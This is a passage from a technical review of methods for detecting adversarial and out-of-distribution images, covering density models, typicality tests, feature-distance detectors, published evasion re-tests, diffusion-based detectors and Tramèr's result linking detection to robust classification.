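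A density model can match the distribution of real examples exactly and still assign higher density to other inputs. Suppose real examples have 3,072 coordinates, each drawn independently from N(0,1), and other inputs are drawn the same way but with every coordinate halved. The halved inputs lie closer to the density's peak at 0. The log density of N(0,1) at x is x²/2 below its peak, a gap that averages 0.5 for a real coordinate and 0.125 for a halved one. Over 3,072 coordinates the difference adds up to 1,152, so a typical halved input has a density e^1152, or about 10^500, times that of a typical real example.

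Nalisnick and colleagues argue that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10 in this sense, with roughly the same average colours but less variation. They checked this for flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere. Approximating the log density by a quadratic curve, they calculated by how much the average for house numbers should exceed the average for CIFAR-10:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

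The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of the house numbers in the three colour channels. The α's depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the model's simple distribution. Since every term is a square times a positive number, no choice of weights can make the result negative. This would explain why averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. It also fits a direct test, in which reducing the variation in images by making them greyer raised their density.

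The quadratic approximation is crude, and the calculation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, whose stretching factor varies from image to image. In that model, house numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images under the simple distribution, but the stretching factor more than offset the difference. Still, the account fits the flat-colour images and the noisy ones equally well, since plain images get a high density and busy ones a low density, whatever they show.

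### Does typicality repair this?

In the Gaussian example, the all-zero input has the highest density but looks nothing like a real example. A real example's squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so its length is close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at zero is about 10^667 times higher than at that distance, but the region near zero has so little volume that practically no examples fall there.

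Nalisnick later co-wrote a proposal to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the idea. It relies on the *typical set*, the inputs whose log density is close to the average for real examples. For a single input x, the condition is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon,$$

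where H is the average of −log p over real examples and ϵ here is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget. For the Gaussian, the left side works out as half the difference between the squared length of x and 3,072. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test accepts lengths between about 54.0 and 56.8. It therefore rejects the all-zero input and the halved inputs, whose length is about 27.7.

But length is only one property that real examples share. Li and colleagues point out that the average of the coordinates is equally predictable, since it is always close to 0, and that there is no way to tell from the data which of the two to check. The table also includes an input whose coordinates are all exactly 1. Its length is √3,072, which is typical, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

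| Input | Length | Low-density test | Typicality test (length) | Test of the average coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual real example | 55.4 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| All coordinates 0 | 0 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Real example, halved | 27.7 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| All coordinates 1 | 55.4 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Testing for typicality improves detection of unrelated images that are too plain, but it probably does little against an adaptive attack. The attack by Uesato and colleagues raised the density of images from well below normal to above that of the originals, so an attacker could presumably also stop within the normal range.

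### Ratios and complexity corrections

Other repairs supply the density of other inputs that the Bayes ratio requires, scoring an input by p(x) divided by a background density. An image that has a high p(x) only because it is plain then gains nothing if the background model also gives it a high density. The figures for Glow show how this works when the alternative is known. The model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded house numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension, while a model trained on house numbers encoded them at 2.057. The ratio therefore favours the correct source by about 1,000 bits per image, although the CIFAR-10 model alone assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

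A defender who doesn't know the alternative distribution has to choose a background distribution. Le Lan and Dinh list several proposed options: the real distribution blurred with noise, a broader distribution that contains the real one, and the distribution implied by a file compressor. Using the last is called a *complexity correction*. A compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^−L, so the corrected score compares the density model's bits with L. A flat-colour image takes 0.589 × 3,072 ≈ 1,800 bits under the Glow model, but a good compressor can store it in a few bytes. The density model uses far more bits than a general-purpose tool, which suggests that the image is not the kind it learned.

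This is a sensible answer to the problem of plain images, but it may make small perturbations harder to detect. PixelDefend's detector worked because perturbations add unpredictable detail, which also makes an image harder to compress. Dividing by the compressor's probability would therefore cancel part of the signal. A background made by adding noise to real images seems better suited to detecting perturbations, but it assumes that the attack will look like noise, which may not be true of an adaptive attack.

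### The objection from coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that better estimates cannot fix the low-density test or typicality, because both depend on the choice of coordinates, as in the percentile example. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same result in any coordinates that preserve all the information, but density-based detectors do not.

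The violation can be as large as one likes. Take single numbers with density p and choose any positive score s, bounded away from zero, that the density should have in the new coordinates. The new coordinate is

$$z = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

A change of coordinates that stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x) divides the density p(x) by that factor, leaving s(x). The right choice of coordinates can therefore make a perfect density model rank inputs in any order, including the reverse of the original. For images, changing only one coordinate is enough.

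Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, this problem remains even if the distribution in the new coordinates is fixed, as it is when a flow turns images into a standard bell curve. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a small disc, and two points lie opposite each other at the same distance from its centre. Rotate the points at that distance by half a turn, and points further out by less and less, down to no rotation at the rim. This swaps the two points but leaves the data evenly spread. The proof extends this to almost any distribution by first transforming the data so that they are evenly spread, then undoing that transformation after the rotation. An ordinary input and an outlier can therefore exchange densities while the distribution as a whole stays exactly the same, so judging inputs by typicality fails too.

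Le Lan and Dinh also respond to Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the house-number result to inaccurate models. If the two kinds of image never overlap, the true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and a perfect model would reject it. No smooth, invertible change of coordinates can make a zero density positive, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection fails in this case. They reply that the slightest Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density, and they assume a positive density throughout. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the true distribution gives some images zero density, which sensor noise makes doubtful. In practice, deep density models give every input a positive density, so a defender who uses one has to set a rejection threshold above zero either way.

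The argument also applies less directly to digital images than to continuous data. A CIFAR-10 image has a finite number of possible values, and PixelCNN gives each one a probability that doesn't change when the images are relabelled. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction doesn't carry over to discrete inputs, but note that the choice of which inputs to treat as identical is just as arbitrary. For example, recording brightness in 256 logarithmic steps would merge some shades and separate others.

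They also concede that hardly anyone designs coordinates to mislead a detector. The threshold in the PixelCNN experiment caught 99.7% of the unaware attacks, so pixel coordinates clearly suit some purposes. The argument shows that this success depended on a match between the coordinates and the kind of anomaly, which a more accurate density would not by itself provide.

### Do better models detect more?

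Li and colleagues tested this on three kinds of generative model. The simplest was a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, fitted to the features that an ImageNet classifier computes from real images. They then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the Gaussians' measured shape, step by step, with a sphere. The density the model assigned to real images fell, but the AUROC for detecting images of new classes rose at every step.

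They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that modelled faces worst detected poorly, so some accuracy helped, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the flows modelled faces better.

Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator trained on ImageNet. They scored images by the model's training loss, which is low when it removes noise well. This score was fairly good at detecting that iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals came from outside ImageNet, but it failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. It seems to have learned to clean up images in general, which is useful for generating pictures but makes its loss a poor test of whether an image belongs to ImageNet.

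A more detailed model can also be worse at detecting unusual inputs, because it captures differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only ten of cat. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the breeds correctly will give every dog a score a hundred times more suspicious than any cat's, which doesn't help detect images that are neither, such as aeroplanes.

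These experiments give reason to doubt that progress in image generation will solve the problem. However, none of them used adversarial inputs, so they don't show how a better density model would have performed against Uesato and colleagues' attack.

### Diffusion models with many scores

Recent diffusion-based detectors mostly don't estimate a density. They add noise to an input, use the model to remove it, and measure errors in the denoising. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) cites versions from 2023 and 2024 that reconstruct masked parts of an image, look for anomalies along the denoising path, or compare the model's internal features before and after denoising.

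The paper's own method, DISC, keeps many measurements instead of one. It adds noise at up to 20 levels and compares each noisy image with its denoised version by pixel differences, local structure, similarity as measured by another neural network, the stability of the diffusion model's internal features, and statistics of texture and frequency. The results form one long list of numbers. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then learns from real examples which lists are normal. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a list as suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

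Jaziri and colleagues justify the extra measurements with a theorem about detectors that rely on a single score. Unless the score almost always identifies the input completely, there are other distributions that produce the same distribution of scores as real examples. In the Gaussian example, suppose a source draws real examples but flips the sign of the first coordinate whenever it is negative. The lengths, and therefore the densities, follow the same distribution as before, so no threshold on density can detect the change, even with unlimited data. The proof moves probability between inputs that share a score, which also works for a list of scores if different inputs can share the whole list. Adding measurements therefore makes some of these distributions detectable, but not all of them.

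On ImageNet, DISC reached an average AUROC of 0.740 over several sets of other images, compared with 0.653 for the best of ten established detectors. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.826, better than a diffusion detector that used pixel differences alone (0.753) but slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance (0.842), which uses a classifier's features and needs much less computation. One of the five CIFAR-10 test sets consisted of mirrored photographs, which are arguably real examples, so even an excellent detector might not get close to 1.

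DISC is also meant to tell different kinds of unusual input apart, which would help a defender separate attacks from harmless changes. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind used DISC's measurements to identify the kind correctly for 71.3% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 62.0% of ImageNet inputs. With the older detectors' combined scores instead, the same network was correct for 70.8% and 33.7%. DISC's measurements therefore seem to contain information that the older scores lack, at least for ImageNet.

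There is much less evidence on adversarial inputs. These experiments included only those made by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, which takes a single large step that targets a classifier and ignores the detector. PixelDefend's detector also worked well on attacks of this kind. An adaptive attack on DISC would have to keep many measurements normal at once, which may be harder than controlling one density. These experiments don't test whether it is hard enough to prevent such an attack.

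## Does measuring distance in a network's features work better?

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing, and the CIFAR-10 training image nearest to a new photograph often has a different label. Around 2017, researchers began to build detectors that instead measure distance between *features*, the numbers that a network computes from an image in its inner layers. ResNet-18, for example, reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features and then chooses a label from weighted sums of them. Training makes the features of images in the same class more similar, so two photographs of cats can have similar features even when their pixels are very different.

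Lee and colleagues gave good evidence for this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They calculated the average features of each class and labelled test images by the nearest average. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this was about as accurate as the network itself. They also explained that a detector should not rely on the network's confidence alone, because confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes and can be very high for an input that resembles no training image.

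### Four scoring rules

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used *kernel density*. If φ(x) stands for the features in the last hidden layer and t for the class that the model predicts, the score is

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where X_t contains the training examples of class t and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score is high if many examples of the predicted class have similar features. Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to move an image away from its own class and towards the wrong one, but not all the way. On a few MNIST digits, they watched the density under the original class fall and the density under the wrong class rise, usually crossing near the point where the label changed.

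They also expected the score to miss inputs that ended up very close to the wrong class, so they added a second signal, which measures how much the network's answers vary when random parts of it are switched off (a technique called *dropout*). Together, the two signals reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST.

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) scored an input by how the distances to its neighbours are spread out. Their score, *local intrinsic dimensionality* or LID, applies Pope and colleagues' nearest-neighbour formula for intrinsic dimension to a single input, with k in place of k − 1 in the numerator. It gives 1.4 for neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, but 16 for neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4, because in high dimensions most neighbours lie near the edge of any ball. Ma and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial input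 sits just off the surface of real images, with neighbours from several classes that together span more dimensions than any one class. They illustrate this with two points that each have 50 neighbours and the same average neighbour distance and kernel density, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36. Their detector calculates LID at every layer and learns from clean, noisy and attacked images which values are suspicious.

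How well local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detects adversarial inputs depends on how the attacker made them. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found LID ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had made the inputs using a different model from the target. Attackers who cannot inspect the target model often work this way.

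Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel's *deep k-nearest neighbours*, also from 2018, compares labels directly. At each layer, it finds the training examples with the most similar features and counts how many have a label other than the candidate label j:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ whose label is not } j\}.$$

It then checks what share of held-out clean examples have at least as many disagreeing neighbours as the input. With four layers and 75 neighbours per layer, a clean cat image might have 10 neighbours out of 300 that aren't cats. A dog image altered so that the network classifies it as a cat might have 180, because the early layers still place it among dogs. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to testing for label conflict, though the labels come from neighbours in feature space and not from the unaltered original.

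Lee and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\right).$$

Here μ_c is the average of class c and Σ describes how features vary around their class average. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. With a false alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, this method caught 95.8% of the images from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, compared with 82.9% for LID.

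Lee and colleagues' method succeeded partly because they tuned it on examples of what it had to detect. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network on unrelated images of house numbers from SVHN, the distance in the final layer alone caught 54.5% of them. The figure rose to 96.4% after they combined several layers and adjusted each input slightly to raise its score, but they had chosen the layer weights using examples of house numbers. In a fairer test, they tuned the method on fast gradient attacks alone and found that it still detected more complex ones, although none of those attacks was designed to avoid the detector.

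### Many inputs share the same features

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but ResNet-18's last hidden layer has only 512 features. Any continuous function from 3,072 numbers to 512 must give some different inputs the same output. Around almost any image, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features essentially unchanged. Features are useful partly for this reason, because a classifier has to ignore differences that don't affect the label. But it also means an input can have the features of a real example without looking like one.

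Feature distance also cannot replace the proximity test in the definition of an adversarial input. Such an input lies within ε of its original in pixels, but the model computes the label from the last layer's features, so an attack that changes the label must also change those features. In that layer, the original may be far away, and the nearest real examples may belong to the wrong class and look nothing like the input. The four methods therefore check whether the features are arranged as they usually are for real examples, not whether the input lies near its original. An attacker who can make the features look typical will pass that check, however unusual the image is in other ways.

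### The re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested how easily attackers can do this. They took ten detectors, several of which use features, from seven papers and tested each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. They first tried an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Where useful, they then tried one who knew everything about it or one who knew only how the defender had trained it. The table shows three of the detectors and gives average L2 distances from the original image.

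| Detector and dataset | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Second network that reads inner layers, CIFAR-10 | catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | evades it; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Kernel density, MNIST | detects the attack | evades it; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Kernel density, CIFAR-10 | fails | not needed |
| Variation under dropout, MNIST | catches 75% | evades it; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
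| Variation under dropout, CIFAR-10 | catches 95% | evades it; distance rises about fivefold, to 1.1 |

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker did not try to evade it. The attack looked only for a small change that would produce the wrong label, but in 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density score than its original. On MNIST, the detector did make attacks harder, and people begin to notice the changes at a distance of 3.81. Carlini and Wagner suggest that kernel density helped on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and such classifiers were already known to help on that dataset.

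The dropout detector held up best. The first attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector look much safer than it was. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times larger than before, but people still couldn't see them.

Some apparent signs of an attack were quirks of the dataset. One detector relied on patterns that were much stronger in adversarial digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black in clean digits but which attacks had brightened slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also repeated the group test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Grosse and colleagues had found effective with 50 to 100 images. The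 test failed to detect a stronger attack with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors against strong attacks, including ones designed to evade them, and on datasets besides MNIST. They also recommend releasing code and reporting detection and false alarm rates separately, preferably giving the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. A detector with 60% accuracy may be useful if it never rejects clean images, but it is useless if it rejects many of them.

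### Where features and confidence fail on unrelated images

Measuring distance in features can also fail when nobody is trying to fool the detector. Li and colleagues tested features and confidence on ordinary images from outside the training distribution. In a small example, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the network's training had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from real examples with an AUROC of only 0.537.

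For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they split the detector's errors into two main parts. The first is *indistinguishable features*, where the network has not learned anything that separates real images from outside ones. To measure it, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both kinds of image and tested it on held-out images. A normal detector has no outside examples, so they treated the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature-based method could achieve, and its shortfall from a perfect score as irreducible error.

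The second part is *irrelevant features*, where some features contain useful information but the detector has no way to identify them. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each following N(0,1) for real examples, and one of them shifts by 3 for outside images. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC falls to about 0.67 if the detector instead adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, as the Mahalanobis distance does, because random variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift.

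Li and colleagues measured this effect by using outside images to choose which combinations of features to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but a choice that improved detection on one collection of outside images worsened it on others. A defender with only real examples therefore cannot know which features to keep, for much the same reason that someone with only a sample from N(0,1) cannot know whether to reject high values or low ones.

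Larger models help, but slowly. The largest one tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on internet-scale data. The outside images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects that don't belong to any of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Over 5% irreducible error remained, and the best practical detector did considerably worse than the oracle. "Irreducible" may be too strong, because the oracle is linear and sees only one layer. A more flexible classifier might separate more of the images, and Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one.

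Detectors based on confidence have a different problem. They measure uncertainty about the label, which differs from uncertainty about where an image came from. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is unsure which one to name. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about images unlike their training data. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled actual trucks, and larger networks were often very confident about pictures of stripes.

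One study tested 14 models on three collections of outside images, setting the confidence threshold so that each detector accepted 95% of real examples. That threshold also accepted 66.5% of outside images on average, and three other measures based on the models' outputs accepted over 60%. For the largest DINOv2 model, the rate on ImageNet-OOD was 56%.

Several obvious improvements didn't solve the problem. Adding the confidence score to the Mahalanobis score helped on textures but gave no clear gain on the other collections. Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images usually improved detection, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten points on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of the original classes. Methods that measure uncertainty about the model's own weights became less useful as the training data grew, because more data reduces that uncertainty without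 reducing the variety of outside images.

### What carries over to attacks

These percentages don't estimate how many attacks would succeed. The network confused dogs with cats because nobody had trained it to tell them apart. An attacker usually starts from a class that the network knows and can change the image only by ε. If the features hardly change within that distance, the model will probably classify the attacked image correctly.

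The reasons for the failures do apply to adversarial inputs, and an attacker can exploit them. A dog can have cat-like features by accident, and an attacker can search for an input that has them. Standard attacks also aim for a wrong answer, often a confident one, so high confidence does little to rule out an attack.

Knowing the attack does not guarantee accurate detection. Carlini and Wagner's second network had an advantage similar to the oracle's because it was trained on the features of both clean and attacked images. It caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The useful signal depends on the source of the inputs, as does the best choice of features for OOD images, and here the attacker can change the source.

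### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors still look for signs of an attack in how a network responds to an input. The method in Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, covers part of an image with a small dark square, records the classifier's probabilities for each class, and repeats this with the square in different positions. If p_ij is the probability of class j with the square in position i, the score is the average entropy,

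$$H = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{j=1}^m p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij},$$

for n positions and m classes. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and about 3.32 when it considers ten classes equally likely. The default threshold is 0.1, slightly more than the entropy of a prediction with 99% confidence and the remaining 1% on one other class. The idea is that adversarial images lie close to a boundary between classes, so covering a small part of the image makes the classifier unsure.

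The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, none of which took the detector into account. With a 7 × 7 square and a ResNet-18 that was 96% accurate, the detector caught 97% of images from an attack that changes a few selected pixels, with a false alarm rate of 5%, calculated from its precision and recall. It caught 75% and 81% of images from two versions of the repeated gradient attack, but the false alarm rates, calculated the same way, were 23% and 56%. The paper also chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

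The detector's weaker results on repeated gradient attacks are worrying because these attacks can push an image well past the decision boundary, where covering part of it no longer makes the classifier unsure. An attacker who knew about the detector could push images that far on purpose. Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector, which also relies on the classifier's answers being unstable, so this detector needs a similar test before anyone can judge its security.

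Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Their detector takes features from four stages of a network, reduces each set to 128 numbers, and measures how similar the four sets are to one another. A small network then learns from clean and attacked images which patterns indicate an attack. The method is mainly designed to reuse the detector when the classifier is replaced. It learns a correction that makes the new network's features resemble the old ones. Across CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of ten-class photographs), with ε = 8/255, the average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network.

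Among the individual attacks, the detector did better against the longer ones, with an AUROC of 0.836 against a single gradient step, 0.874 against 20 steps and 0.912 against a different attack with 100 steps. More steps should make it easier to evade the detector, so the longer attacks probably weren't finding the most damaging inputs. They did fool the classifier, whose accuracy fell to about 9%. But each attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and much of the longer optimization may have gone into making the classifier's errors worse. The paper also gives no detection rate at a low false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many attacks the detector would stop in practice.

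*Learning to Verify* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, trains a separate network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answer. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original label from images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier too. The detector rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. Features are used only in training, where "activation signatures" (patterns of inner-layer activity typical of each class) help generate attacked images whose inner-layer activity resembles that of the wrong class.

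Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked this detector and four simpler ones, with ε = 8/255 in the L∞ metric. The table gives the AUROC for each. The Mahalanobis distance here is a simplified version that treats features as independent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |
| Learned from inner-layer activity | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
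| Energy (computed from all class scores) | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Highest class probability | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means that almost every attacked image scored as less suspicious than almost every clean one. The same thing happened when Uesato and colleagues attacked a density model on pixels and produced adversarial images with a higher density than the originals, so moving from pixels to features did not prevent this failure.

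The verifier did much better, but 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 still got past it at a false alarm rate of about 5.5%. Two other L∞ attacks not used in training gave almost the same results, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on the particular attack algorithm. It does depend on the metric. With an L2 attack, 96% of the adversarial images got past it on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10.

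The signatures contributed little to detection. Without them, the verifier was slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC under attack rose from 0.791 to 0.832. Removing the training on attacked images did far more damage. In one CIFAR-10 run, it lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010 and let 99.8% of attacks through. The verifier's advantage therefore comes mostly from learning to classify attacked images correctly, and very little from measuring whether their features look typical.

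## Is detecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr proves that detecting an adversarial input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag the input as adversarial, while a robust classifier has to recover what the input showed before the attack. But anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to ε could use it to build a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2. The classifier might be far too slow to run, but building it would take no extra data.

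### Risk with and without rejection

Let x be a random real example with true label y. The ordinary *risk* of a model f is the probability that it gets x wrong:

$$R(f) = P\left[f(x) \neq y\right].$$

The *robust risk* of a classifier is the probability that an attacker can find an error within ε of x:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = P\left[f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\right].$$

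A detector may also answer ⊥, and the attacker gains nothing from an input that it rejects. Its robust risk is therefore

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = P\left[f(x) \neq y, \text{ or } f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\right].$$

Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. This definition does not penalize a detector for rejecting a perturbed input, even when the perturbation is harmless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) builds on Tramèr's definition and adds a loss for rejections, which seems sensible for a defender whose inputs also contain ordinary noise.

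### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε on most real examples. Tramèr's classifier uses it as follows on an input x′:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search everything within ε/2 of x′ for an input z that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for z.
3. If there is no such z, output a random label.

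To see why this works, take a real example x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct, because x′ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search can't come back empty, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other input z first, but by the triangle inequality

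$$d(x,z) \le d(x,x') + d(x',z) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust everywhere within ε of x, so any label it gives z must be y. The classifier therefore labels x′ correctly in every case, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its accuracy on clean inputs is also at least as high as the detector's, because it outputs the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

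The search doesn't have to find x, or even a real example. Any accepted input within ε/2 will do.

On the number line, real examples lie between 0 and 1 (label A) and between 3 and 4 (label B), and this time the defender knows the intervals and rejects everything outside them. An attacker who wants a wrong label must move an input from one interval to the other, and the nearest ends, 1 and 3, are 2 apart, so the detector stops every attack that shifts an input by less than 2. Suppose ε = 1.9 and the attacker moves 1.0 by 0.9, to 1.9. The detector rejects 1.9, so the classifier searches within ε/2 = 0.95 of it, from 0.95 to 2.85. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0.95 and 1.0, and they all have the label A.

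Choosing the nearest interval corrects any shift below 1, but no more. If the attacker moves 1.0 to 2.2, the nearest interval is B's, so the classifier gets it wrong, but the detector still correctly rejects 2.2. For shifts between 1 and 2, the defender can tell that the input was changed but can't recover its original value.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on x′, then searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for x′.

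If the classifier is robust within ε/2 of x, an attacker cannot beat this detector by moving x to some x′ within ε. The detector accepts x′ only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of x′. That includes the point halfway between x and x′, which the classifier labels correctly because it is also within ε/2 of x. Any x′ that the detector accepts therefore has the correct label too.

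On the number line, a classifier that splits the two classes at 2 is robust to shifts of 0.9. The detector built from it rejects everything between 1.1 and 2.9, and an attacker who starts at 1.0 would need a shift of more than 1.8 to get past it. (The argument needs a halfway point, which exists for L2 and L∞ distance. It doesn't always exist when distance is the number of changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two that differ in one pixel.)

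Unlike the other direction, this one lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The new detector also rejects clean inputs that lie too close to the classifier's boundary, so its accuracy on clean inputs drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the first construction to a standard method for repairing messages. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect one or two flips among the three copies but can reliably correct only one. The only valid messages are 000 and 111, so if noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid message, such as 011, and knows there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, here 111. That is right if noise flipped one bit, but wrong if the sender transmitted 000 and noise flipped two.

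In general, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. By analogy, real examples are the valid messages and an adversarial perturbation is the noise. But a sender and receiver agree on the valid messages in advance, while a defender has to learn them from a sample.

Knowing that some real example lies near an input doesn't settle the input's label. If the defender could reliably identify the real example the attacker started from, that example's label would be correct and there would be no need to reject the input. Tramèr's theorem shows that a robust detector comes close to this even if it never identifies the original. If the detector is robust at ε, its pattern of acceptances and rejections determines the correct label for every input within ε/2 of the examples it protects, so building such a detector doesn't avoid the hard part of classification.

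Several known limits on robust classifiers therefore extend to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have high robust risk at a certain distance ε. Any detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance as ε/2, apparently by mistake, since the theorem yields 2ε.) Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, and this result extends to detectors in the same way.

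### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Each had reported results at some distance ε, and he compared them with the best robust classifier available at ε/2. Where a detector's paper gave only separate error rates, he added them up:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false alarm rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{error rate on clean inputs}.$$

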